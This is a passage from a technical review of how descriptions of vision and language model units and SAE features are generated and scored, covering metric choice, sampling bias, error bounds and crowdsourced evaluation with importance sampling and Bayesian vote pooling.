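For about 5,000 of the 7,690 working features, the best of three descriptions had an overlap of at least 0.2 and an activation of at least 0.3. The other features, roughly a third, had no adequate description by these fairly modest standards.

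### Naming the animal instead of the background

Other features showed the same mismatch as the one described as a bird perched on a branch, for which steering suggested only branches and berries. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 features with the largest difference in overlap between steering and top-image descriptions. The steering description often named a background where the top-image description named an animal. They had Gemma 3 27B sort the descriptions into "background", "animal" and "other", and counted how often a feature's steering description was sorted as background and its top-image description as animal.

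| Encoder and method | With masks | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, top images | 23 | 125 |
| Gemma 3, hybrid | 12 | 116 |
| InternVL3, top images | 19 | 125 |
| InternVL3, hybrid | 13 | 117 |

With heatmaps, the explainer named an animal in 125 of 300 cases (41.7%) for both encoders. (The paper prints 47.7% for Gemma 3, which doesn't match its own count.) The explainer probably makes this error because a heatmap leaves the animal in full view, and it names the most striking object even though the green patches are on the branches behind it. A mask removes most of the animal, which makes it less distracting. Adding the feature's direction roughly halved the errors with Gemma 3's masks, which were already few, but barely reduced the many errors with heatmaps.

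Ferrando and colleagues chose the 300 features for their large disagreements, so these figures are not error rates for features in general. The paper also reports zero errors for steering, but steering can't be wrong by this measure, because its own description decides whether a feature counts as a background feature. The high overlap scores do support steering in these cases, and so does the branch example. The largest Gemma 3 tends to describe a bird when nothing is there, but with the branch feature added it described branches and no bird. Still, nobody has checked all 300 features by removing the animals from the photographs and measuring the activation again.

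Heatmaps did better than masks on the ranking score, despite causing many more of these errors. For Gemma 3's top images, the score rose from 0.723 with masks to 0.791 with heatmaps. One explanation is that masked images are hard to recognize. An animal's species is obvious from a whole photograph but not from a few square fragments of fur. The ranking score may also fail to penalize context errors. An image generated from "a bird perched on a branch amid blossoms" will contain a branch, so it can strongly activate a branch feature even though the description focuses on the bird. The overlap score penalizes this error more, because the segmentation model marks the bird while the feature fires elsewhere. On that score, masks beat heatmaps for both encoders.

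Two other papers report a clear benefit from heatmaps. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model changes when it learns to process images. GPT-4o-mini described features from up to five top-activating samples, each with an image and a question, and a model then judged which new samples fitted the description. Overlaying heatmaps typically raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by about 0.2 in early results. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure in the same words. The two papers share most of their authors and describe the same procedure, so this is probably one result reported twice.

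The gain is compatible with the context errors, partly because Naghashyar and colleagues compared heatmaps with plain photographs, whereas Ferrando and colleagues compared them with masks. A heatmap can be better than a plain photograph and still be worse than a mask at directing attention away from the bird.

Naghashyar and colleagues also studied different features, those for spatial relations, such as one object facing another or standing beside it. An explainer needs to see both objects to describe "beside", so the surroundings are relevant rather than distracting. The paper's heatmaps show where the attention heads that contribute most to a feature attend, rather than where the feature itself fires.

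The F1 score would also miss most context errors, because the judge had to separate samples that activate the feature from randomly chosen ones. If nearly all the activating images of a branch feature contain birds, "birds" will separate them from random images almost as well as "branches". The test was also small, with two short rounds per feature. In a test with five activating samples and no false alarms, recognizing all five instead of three raises F1 from 0.75 to 1, so two answers can produce a larger gain than the one reported. Batra and colleagues treat these descriptions only as a qualitative check.

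Finally, both the explainer and the judge received the heatmaps. Some of the gain may therefore come from the heatmaps helping the judge locate the relevant image regions, rather than from better descriptions. Giving the heatmaps only to the explainer would separate the two effects.

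## Which scores reward a correct description?

Two scores can rank the same descriptions differently. In the steering experiments, heatmaps raised the ranking score of Gemma 3's descriptions but lowered their overlap score. Deciding which score to trust is easier when all the scores compare the same two lists.

A description of a unit can be tested by comparing two lists made from the same set of images. The first records the unit's activation on each image when it is run through the model. The second records which images the description applies to, according to a judge who hasn't seen the activations. If the description is right, the judge's marks will match the activations. The description "dog faces" can therefore fail, because the unit may not activate on a marked image or may activate on an unmarked one.

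The images used to score a description should be new to the explainer. Some recent work on language models follows the same rule. For example, *NeuronScope* (2026) scores each description on a validation set by how well the activations predicted from it match the real ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues call this scheme NeuronEval. They fitted evaluations from 19 studies of vision and language models into it and found that the evaluations differ in four choices: the metric (the formula that compares the two lists), the source of the marks, the granularity, and the dataset. The marks can come from an existing labelled dataset, crowd workers, a model, or the prompts of an image generator. Using the prompts leaves the marks incomplete, since ordinary photographs that fit the description count as unmarked. As for granularity, Network Dissection compares individual pixels, while most newer methods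 compare whole images.

Oikarinen and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover every evaluation. Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with phrases people had written, a comparison that doesn't use activations. Oikarinen and colleagues consider this method unreliable because it assumes each unit has one correct description. Their scheme also leaves out descriptions of how a unit affects the model's output.

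### Five formulas and a unit for pets

Several metrics need a yes-or-no answer to whether the unit fires on an image. Researchers usually count a fixed share of the images with the highest activations, such as the top 5%, as firing. Let $n_a$ be the number of images on which the unit fires, $n_d$ the number to which the description applies, and $n_{ad}$ the number for which both are true. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{ad}}{n_a}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{n_{ad}}{n_d}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,n_{ad}}{n_a + n_d}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{n_{ad}}{n_a + n_d - n_{ad}}.$$

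F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either of them is low. IoU is the intersection over union used in Network Dissection, but computed over images instead of pixels. F1 and IoU always rank descriptions in the same order, because $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1 + \mathrm{IoU})$.

Correlation uses the activations themselves and needs no cutoff. If $a_i$ is the activation on image $i$, $d_i$ the mark (0, 1, or a probability in between), and $N$ the number of images, the correlation is

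$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \bar a)(d_i - \bar d)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_d},$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar d$ are the averages of the two lists and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_d$ their standard deviations. It is 1 when the marks rise and fall exactly in step with the activations and 0 when there is no linear relationship.

Some authors treat the unit as a detector of the concept, rather than treating the description as a predictor of the unit. This swaps the names "recall" and "precision", so readers who compare papers should check the definitions.

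The pet unit from the first section, tested on two dogs, a cat and three other animals, shows how the scores differ. Oikarinen and colleagues calculated recall, precision and IoU for four descriptions, and the table adds F1 and correlation.

| Description | Recall | Precision | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
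| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | undefined |

"Animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" and "cat" each have perfect precision. Only the last three scores single out "pet". The correlation for "animal" is undefined because "animal" applies to every image and so doesn't distinguish between them.

In the most common check, people look at a unit's top-activating images and say whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall. *Beyond Top Activations* confirms that crowd evaluations typically stop at those images, in large part because of cost.

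### "Animal" on 10,000 images

The pet example is small enough that "animal" still gets an IoU of 0.5. With more realistic numbers, it does far worse. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 otter images in a set of 10,000, and 4,000 of the images show animals. "Animal" then has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.025 (100/4,000), and a correlation of about 0.12.

Marking 10,000 images for every description takes a lot of work, so researchers often use *top-and-random sampling*, in which half of the test images are chosen from those that make the unit fire most strongly and the other half are chosen at random. With 25 of each, all the top images show otters. About 10 of the random images will show animals, and most likely none of the 25 will make the unit fire. The table compares the scores for the description "animal".

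| Score | All 10,000 images | 25 top and 25 random images |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| IoU | 0.025 | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The description and the unit are the same in both columns. The scores rise because otters make up 1% of the full dataset but half of the sample, which includes only ten of the thousands of animals that don't activate the unit. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might well publish the description. Using F1 or correlation instead of recall is therefore not enough if the sample overstates how often the unit fires.

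### Removing and adding marks

Oikarinen and colleagues test which metrics can be trusted on a full dataset by taking marks that are correct for a unit and damaging them in two ways. The *missing labels test* deletes each mark with a probability of one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that fires on all cats. The *extra labels test* adds marks to random images until the number of marks has doubled, which imitates a description that is too broad. A metric should give the damaged marks a lower score in both tests.

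They tested 18 metrics on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers trained on ImageNet, Places365 and bird photographs, and two versions of the language model GPT-2. For each metric, they counted the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also simulated ideal units, which match a concept perfectly and fire on anything from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. A metric passes if the share exceeds 90% both on average for real units and for ideal ones. The table gives the results for real units.

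| Metric | Score falls when marks are removed | Score falls when marks are added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99% | 96% | Unclear |
| WPMI | 96% | 59% | Unclear |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | Misses broad descriptions |
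| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | Misses broad descriptions |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | Misses broad descriptions |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 88% | 60% | Misses broad descriptions |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | Misses narrow descriptions |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Misses narrow descriptions |
| Inverse AUC | 53% | 100% | Misses narrow descriptions |
| Mean activation difference | 60% | 99% | Misses narrow descriptions |
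| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Misses both |
| Spearman correlation | 64% | 49% | Misses both |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 80% | 60% | Misses both |

Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting the averages. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for graded marks. It summarizes in one number the precision and recall at successively lower cutoffs for "the description applies". Accuracy is the share of images on which the mark and the unit agree. Balanced accuracy calculates that share separately for firing and silent images, then averages the two. AUC is the chance that a firing image has a higher mark than a silent one. The inverse metrics swap the roles of marks and activations. The mean activation difference compares the average activation on marked and unmarked images. Spearman correlation uses ranks instead of values, and WPMI is the kind of score that CLIP-Dissect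 uses.

Deleting marks at random doesn't change precision on average, so precision falls for roughly half of the units. WPMI passes or fails depending on its settings, and inverse AUPRC fails only for ideal units that fire on about half of the inputs.

### Why rare concepts defeat most metrics

Most of the failures occur because the score counts images where the description correctly predicts that the unit won't fire. If an ideal unit fires on 10 of 10,000 images, and a description is so broad that it covers those 10 and 10 others, half of its predictions that the unit will fire are wrong. Accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, because the description is still right about the other 9,980 images. F1 falls to 0.67 and IoU to 0.5, because neither formula counts those images.

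More generally, if an ideal unit fires on a share $\gamma$ of the images, doubling the marks lowers accuracy by $\gamma$ and balanced accuracy by $\gamma/(2(1-\gamma))$. Both drops shrink towards zero as the unit becomes rarer, while F1 always falls by 1/3 and IoU by 1/2. When units fire on more than a tenth of the images, recall is the only metric that can't detect the extra marks at all. But training pushes SAE features to fire rarely, so accuracy and balanced accuracy are least reliable for the units on which people now most need them.

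Inverse AUC has the opposite weakness. If a description covers only 5 of the 10 images, the score falls by less than 0.001. Those 5 still rank above nearly all of the others, and the 5 it misses hardly affect the average because they join almost 10,000 unmarked images. INVERT chooses concepts by inverse AUC, which probably contributes to its tendency to choose narrow answers such as three kinds of truck. Network Dissection's IoU and the correlation that Linear Explanations uses are less prone to this weakness.

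Combining two flawed metrics can also produce one that passes both tests, but only if their flaws differ. The harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and its inverse passes both, for the same reason that F1 does better than recall or precision alone.

### How much a pass is worth

The verdicts mostly stayed the same when the details of the tests changed. Oikarinen and colleagues removed and added different amounts, varied the minimum drop from 0.0001 to 0.01, and replaced the random marks with real subcategories and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Individual figures changed a lot. With real broader categories, for example, balanced accuracy detected 65% of the overly broad descriptions in one network instead of none, but this was still well short of a pass.

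However, IoU and F1 did well partly because of how the correct descriptions were chosen. Nobody knows the right description for a unit in a hidden layer, so for those units the researchers treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct. Because that concept was chosen for its high IoU, changing its marks will almost always lower the IoU.

IoU and F1 also passed only on average. On the output units of a Places365 classifier, where the right answers are known, deleting half of the marks lowered both scores for just 57% of units. The cutoff for firing may be so high that marked images far outnumber firing ones. In that case, deleting half of the marks roughly halves both the overlap and the union, so their ratio barely changes. AUPRC also missed the threshold in this setting, falling for 84% of units, but correlation fell for 99%.

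Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing the tests is necessary but not sufficient. A drop of 0.001 is enough to count, though in practice nobody would notice so small a difference between two descriptions. The tests also cover only descriptions that are too broad or too narrow, which the researchers argue are most real errors. "Dog faces" is too narrow for a unit that also responds to cupcakes, and "grass" is too broad for one that needs an animal nearby. "Lobster" is also wrong for the unit that responds to crustaceans and wind instruments, and "water" is wrong for a unit that responds to blue because it covers some images it shouldn't and misses others it should cover. A metric that detects each of these faults separately will probably detect the combination, but the tests don't check that.

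### Units whose function is known

A second, stricter test checks whether a metric scores the right description above wrong ones. It requires units whose function is known, such as the output unit for "goldfish" in an image classifier. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of such a unit with a description from a list. The result is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one, and close to 0 if the scores are random. They ran the test in ten settings, including some with GPT-2.

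The table shows the average for selected metrics and two of the ten settings. Both settings use a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. One includes only ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the other adds 400 broader categories, both as units and as possible descriptions.

| Metric | Average of ten settings | Classes only | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
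| Cosine similarity | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Recall | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

All of these metrics look excellent when the candidate descriptions are only classes, because an image of a goldfish is hardly ever also an image of a school bus, so the wrong descriptions are easy to reject. Once "fish" and "animal" are on the list, recall drops to 0.08 because it gives both the same top score as "goldfish". A metric that does well at naming output units may therefore have been tested only against easy alternatives. When models write descriptions in their own words, the alternatives are much harder to reject, because almost any phrase has a slightly broader version that also fits the top images.

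Correlation came first on average, probably because it keeps the difference between strong and weak activations, which recall, precision, F1 and IoU discard. It also doesn't need a cutoff that suits every unit. But when SigLIP rather than people supplied the marks for ImageNet and Places365, AUPRC was the best metric in all three settings (0.75 compared with 0.70 for correlation in the hardest one). Spearman correlation averaged only 0.09. It gives weight to the order of the thousands of images that barely activate a unit, and a description doesn't predict that order.

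These results come mostly from output units and other units trained to match a labelled concept. Hidden units may match concepts less neatly, so the exact order of the leading metrics may not hold for them.

Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to every activation, a defect that neither test exposes. Suppose the otter unit has an activation of 1 on its 100 images and 0 on the rest, and we add 1 to every activation. This changes nothing important about the unit, because the next layer can subtract the constant. But the cosine similarity for "otter" falls from 1 to 0.20, while a description that fits all 10,000 images, such as "a photograph", now scores 0.995. The correlation for "otter" is still 1, because correlation subtracts the average first. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to the activations of units trained to detect features of birds, cosine similarity's result in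 the known-function test fell from 0.90 to 0.04. (Those figures are from their table; their text gives 0.99 and 0.01.) No other metric changed, so correlation is a better choice than cosine similarity.

### High scores from ten excerpts

Top-and-random sampling spread from research on language models. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL and then scored each description by *simulation*. GPT-4 used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to Huang and colleagues, each neuron's score was based on ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

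Huang and colleagues audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. They read each description as a claim that the neuron fires on *all and only* the text that fits it, and tested the two halves separately. They looked for text that fits but doesn't activate the neuron by having GPT-3.5 Turbo list 20 words or phrases covered by the description and put each into a sentence. They looked for text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit by searching a large corpus for strings on which it fires and asking GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the description covered them. They checked the generated sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

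The average precision of 0.64 and recall of 0.50 correspond to an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0, so the real ones contained information about their neurons. However, a neuron described as responding to reflexive pronouns fired on "themselves" but not on "herself", and it also fired in a sentence about a doorknob.

The correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1, so among these neurons a higher score didn't indicate a better description. The audit somewhat overstates the problem, for two reasons. All 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that makes any relationship harder to detect. The audit also counted every activation above zero as firing, so a description could lose recall for missing activations too weak to matter. But these limitations don't explain errors such as describing a neuron as firing on "days of the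 week" when it doesn't fire on Thursday.

Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score so well. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000". The error can show up only if "2001" happens to occur in one of the five random excerpts, and if a share $q$ of all excerpts contain it, the probability of that is

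$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

For a rare word, this is close to zero. Testing the description on text chosen because it contains "2001" would expose the mistake immediately.

A larger sample can still fail to show that a description is too broad. If a description of the otter unit wrongly includes beavers, which appear in another 100 of the 10,000 images, its correlation on the full dataset is 0.70. But a sample of 25 top and 25 random images has only a $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or 22%, chance of including a beaver. Without one, "otters and beavers" scores the same as "otters". Simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues closely match this calculation. For ideal units, the top-and-random correlation detected the wrongly included inputs 92.8% of the time when the unit fired on 10% of inputs, 22.6% when it fired on 1%, and 2.7% when it fired on 0.1%.

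EleutherAI, a research group that scores descriptions of language-model features, also warns that simulation scoring is biased toward recall. Its example is a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" covers every activating text, and random texts contain too few other uses of "stop" to show that the description is too broad.

### The same sampling in vision

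Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation to vision SAEs in 2026, and again tested each feature on five top and five random images. They cut each image into 16 patches and had LLaVA 1.5 caption every patch. A language model then described the feature from five other top images and predicted the activation of each patch in the test images. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, vision model and dataset, the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Shuffling the patch captions for one combination lowered the correlation from 0.35 to about −0.01, so the score does depend on what the patches show.

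This test is stricter on patches than on whole images, because the inactive patches of a top image serve as counterexamples. But those patches come from the same few scenes. If a description wrongly covers something that appears in 1% of images, five random images will include it only about 5% of the time. This matters particularly here because most of the terms in the descriptions were rather generic, and top-and-random sampling fails to penalize generic descriptions.

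Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their score with measures that need no description, such as how sparse a feature's activations are and how similar its top images are to one another. None correlated strongly with the simulation score (they set the bar at 0.6), so this result doesn't support replacing the test of a description with one of these measures. It doesn't rule that out either, because the comparison used averages for 27 SAEs rather than individual features, and the simulation score has its own bias.

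Oversampling the top images is acceptable if the calculation corrects for it, as Oikarinen and colleagues note. In the otter example, each of the 25 top images stands for 4 images in the dataset, and each of the 25 random ones for 396. With those weights, the same 50 marks give "animal" a correlation of about 0.12 instead of 0.65. The correction removes the bias, but the result still depends on which images are drawn. Most samples still contain no beavers, and weighting can't account for images outside the sample.

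### How many images, and which ones?

Even without oversampling, a score is only an estimate of how a description would do on all images of the same kind. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far off it can be. For several metrics, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$. For accuracy, $n$ is the number of images. For recall, only the images on which the unit fires count, for precision only those to which the description applies, and for IoU those for which at least one of the two is true. (Yan and colleagues use the names "recall" and "precision" the other way round.)

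At 95% confidence, the margin of error is 0.014 for 10,000 images, 0.14 for 100 and 0.43 for 10. If only 10 images in a huge dataset fit a description, its precision is therefore almost unknown. Typical errors are smaller than these worst-case limits, but the simulations by Yan and colleagues show the same pattern for rare concepts. Accuracy had the smallest error in those simulations, but that is no reason to use it. Almost all of the accuracy score comes from images that neither fit the description nor activate the unit, which makes it easy to estimate but also makes it fail the label tests.

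The margin grows when a program picks the best of many descriptions on the same images, because some will score well by chance. With 1,000 candidates and 100 relevant images, it rises from 0.14 to 0.23, and the winner's true score could be up to 0.46 below the highest true score among the candidates. Testing only the winner on 100 new images brings the margin back to 0.14, which is another reason to keep the test images separate.

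Yan and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a program's answer depends on which images happened to be in the dataset. They create 100 new datasets of the same size by drawing images from the original, allowing repeats, and run the program on each. The user gets a set of labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs, instead of a single label. For units of ResNet-50, Network Dissection's labels changed less from run to run than CLIP-Dissect's, which included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

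A stable label can still be wrong, since a program with no word for vertical rails might return "cradle" every time. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee for their sets, but it assumes that the right concept is on the list and beats every other concept by a clear margin, which is often in doubt.

Resampling also can't show what the dataset lacks. If otters were the only animals in the 10,000 photographs, "animal" would get a perfect score on every metric in this section, with a small margin of error. When OpenAI released the GPT-2 descriptions, it similarly warned that even those with high scores could do very poorly on texts unlike the ones tested. The dataset would need photographs of beavers, dogs and flamingos to test whether "animal" is too broad, and of whatever else might make the unit fire to test whether "otter" is too narrow.

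## How can crowds check descriptions reliably and cheaply?

Calculating a correlation over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes 50,000 decisions per description. Most researchers who paid people to check descriptions instead showed them a few top-activating images and asked how well the description fit them.

### Ratings of the top ten images

Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect this way on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a unit's ten top-activating images with its description, and rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that the two matched. Three workers rated each unit, for up to 200 units in each of five layers of two networks. CLIP-Dissect's descriptions averaged 3.57, while randomly chosen words, shown to some workers as a check, averaged 2.61. CLIP-Dissect's average was therefore only about 40% of the way from the random-word average to a perfect 5.

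Bai and colleagues used the same scale to compare Describe-and-Dissect with three older programs. On ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect averaged 4.15, CLIP-Dissect 3.67, MILAN 3.21 and Network Dissection 3.14. The test somewhat favoured Describe-and-Dissect because the ten images came from its own collection, which includes close-up crops that the other programs never used.

Such ratings measure only recall, so every worker could fairly give "animal" a 5 for the otter unit. They also cover only the strongest activations. To test weaker ones, Oikarinen and Weng drew random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of each unit's activations, using the units that seemed easiest to interpret. The descriptions mostly fitted the top 0.1%, but many images from the other two groups were only slightly related to them. Descriptions of colours fitted the weaker activations better than descriptions of objects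 did. Some of this mismatch is unavoidable because ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images of each class, so even a perfect goldfish detector would have no goldfish images left after the top 0.1%.

### Choosing which images to show

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rating with a simpler task. Workers see a description and 15 images, and select the images that contain the concept. The researchers then estimate the correlation between these selections and the unit's activations over the whole dataset. They chose correlation because it passes the tests for descriptions that are too broad or too narrow. The published version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), has a larger study and revised figures.

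Each decision costs $0.004, so having three workers mark all 50,000 images for one description would cost $600. A random sample is cheaper but often misses rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images show otters, a random sample of 180 contains fewer than two of them on average, and about one sample in six contains none.

The solution is *importance sampling*, which shows people more of the images that matter most to the result and then corrects for the oversampling. The correlation is the average of $A_i D_i$ over all $N$ images, where $A_i$ is the unit's activation on image $i$ and $D_i$ is the mark for that image. Both are standardized by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.

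For an ideal otter unit with the description "otter", each otter image has a product of 99, and each of the other 9,900 images has a product of about 0.01. So 1% of the images account for 99% of the sum. The estimate varies least from sample to sample if each image's chance of selection is proportional to the size of its product, $|A_i D_i|$.

Nobody knows the marks before the study, so the researchers use SigLIP to estimate them. Writing $\hat D_i$ for the estimate, the chance of drawing image $i$ is

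$$q_i = 0.8\,\frac{|A_i \hat D_i|}{\sum_j |A_j \hat D_j|} + 0.2\,\frac{1}{N}.$$

The second term gives every image some chance of being drawn, including those that SigLIP misjudges. To correct for the uneven sampling, the researchers multiply each drawn image's contribution by $1/(N q_i)$. In the otter example, if SigLIP's estimates are accurate, about 143 of 180 images will show otters. Each otter image counts as roughly a hundredth of an image, and each of the other 37 counts as nearly five. This keeps the otter images from inflating the score, which they would do in an uncorrected top-and-random sample.

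Guided sampling needed about 13 times fewer images than random sampling for the same accuracy, while the 2025 version reported about 30 times fewer. A simulation for *Beyond Top Activations* showed that the benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognizes the concept. The simulation grouped 2,048 ResNet-50 units by SigLIP's AUC for recognizing each unit's concept. The errors in the table are the average gap between the estimated and true correlations, as a share of the true correlation, with 180 images per unit.

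| SigLIP's AUC | Units | Error, random sampling | Error, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

Even when SigLIP could barely recognize the concept, guided sampling did no worse than random sampling. Choosing images by activation alone, without SigLIP, gave much of the benefit, so it is a reasonable fallback for medical or satellite images.

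The formula helps less with descriptions that are slightly too broad, such as "otters and beavers". Beavers don't activate the unit, so their products are small, and only about 1% of the images shown will be beavers, about the same share as in a random sample. About one sample in six will contain no beavers, and then the description will score as well as "otter". A much broader description, such as "animal", is easier to catch because about 46 of the 180 images would show other animals.

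### What a "yes" is worth

Workers also make mistakes. The researchers had nine workers mark each of 600 images for ten units whose concepts were ImageNet classes or groups of classes, and compared the marks with ImageNet's labels. About 23% of the marks were wrong. The 2025 version found an error rate of 13% in a smaller test of five units with clear concepts such as "lizard".

Even the lower error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If a concept appears in 100 of 10,000 images and workers err 13% of the time, they will correctly mark 87 of the 100 but also wrongly mark 1,287 of the other 9,900. Only about 6% of the positive marks will then be right, or about 3% if workers err 23% of the time.

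Asking several people helps, provided that the votes are combined sensibly. The researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that an image contains the concept. If $k$ of $m$ workers vote "yes", each errs independently with probability $\eta$, and the probability before any votes (the *prior*) is $\pi$, the result is

$$\frac{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k}}{\pi\,(1-\eta)^k\,\eta^{m-k} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^k\,(1-\eta)^{m-k}}.$$

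The table applies this formula to a concept found in 1% of images when all the workers say "yes".

| Votes | 13% errors | 23% errors |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" | 6% | 3% |
| Two | 31% | 10% |
| Three | 75% | 27% |

A majority vote discards much of this information. With three workers and 23% errors, three "yes" votes mean a 27% probability that the concept is present, while two "yes" votes and a "no" mean only 3%, yet a majority vote counts both as a definite "yes". The Bayesian method uses 0.27 and 0.03 as the marks instead. If errors were random, a perfect description of this concept would get a correlation over the whole dataset of about 0.21 with majority voting and 0.36 with the Bayesian marks.

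Pooling votes this way reduced the number of ratings needed about threefold (fivefold in the 2025 version). Together, the two techniques match the accuracy of random sampling with majority voting while cutting the cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions from about $90,000 to $2,160.

The researchers either set the prior to 5% for every image or used SigLIP's estimate for each image. The exact value of the uniform prior hardly matters, because changing it mostly rescales the marks, which doesn't affect correlation. In the test with ten units, using 180 images and three workers per image, the average error was about 25% with the uniform prior and 20% with SigLIP's. An individual score is therefore rough, but an average over 100 units is more precise.

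The assumption that workers err independently is not quite right. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If errors were independent and equally likely on every image, an error rate of 23% would limit kappa to 0.29, but the workers in the test reached 0.395. They must have shared some mistakes, or agreed where ImageNet's label was wrong or ambiguous. Shared mistakes would make three "yes" votes weaker evidence than the formula implies. The researchers also tried a version in which the error rate varies between images, but it was slightly less accurate overall.

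### Five programs compared

*Beyond Top Activations* used these techniques to compare five programs, chosen using an automatic score based on SigLIP. The programs described 100 random units from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and were limited to one phrase or concept per unit. Three workers marked 180 images for each of the 1,000 descriptions. The table shows the paper's average correlations.

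| Network and pooling | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect | MAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | | | | | |
| Majority vote | 0.122 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| Uniform prior | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.088 |
| SigLIP prior | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.147 | 0.118 | 0.099 |
| **ViT-B/16** | | | | | |
| Majority vote | 0.121 | 0.104 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.072 |
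| Uniform prior | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.064 | 0.069 | 0.056 |
| SigLIP prior | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.117 | 0.090 | 0.126 |

Linear Explanations came first in every row. It also came first in the 2025 version, which cost $720 and used 90 images with two workers per image. Overall averages in that version were between 0.12 and 0.19. Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, the two programs that use language models, did no better than the simpler ones. Describe-and-Dissect had beaten CLIP-Dissect by half a point when people rated top-activating images, but here it tied with CLIP-Dissect only on ResNet-50 when the pooling didn't involve SigLIP, and scored lower in the other rows.

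Oikarinen and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the range of activations each program is designed to describe. Linear Explanations is the only one of the five that fits the whole range. The others focus on high activations, which can make their descriptions too specific. The language-model programs were also less consistent. MAIA produced the best description of one unit, "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature", but returned "Undetermined Selectivity" for some others.

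These explanations are plausible, but Linear Explanations also had an advantage because it was designed to do well on almost exactly the quantity that the study measures. The study is a fair test for anyone who wants to predict activations, but it is less informative about other uses, so the researchers also tested one of those. For each class in three other datasets, they picked the ResNet-50 unit whose description was most similar to the class name and measured how well that unit detected the class. Linear Explanations did best on all three, though only negligibly better than CLIP-Dissect on Places365 (an AUC of 0.727 compared with 0.726).

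All the correlations are low, and poor descriptions are only part of the reason. One ResNet-50 unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, so no single phrase could describe it well. Some units in the vision transformer were much easier to describe, such as one that seems to fire only on ibexes and mountain goats, and their descriptions scored above 0.5. Workers' errors also lower the scores, especially for rare concepts. The ranking of the programs is therefore more informative than the scores.

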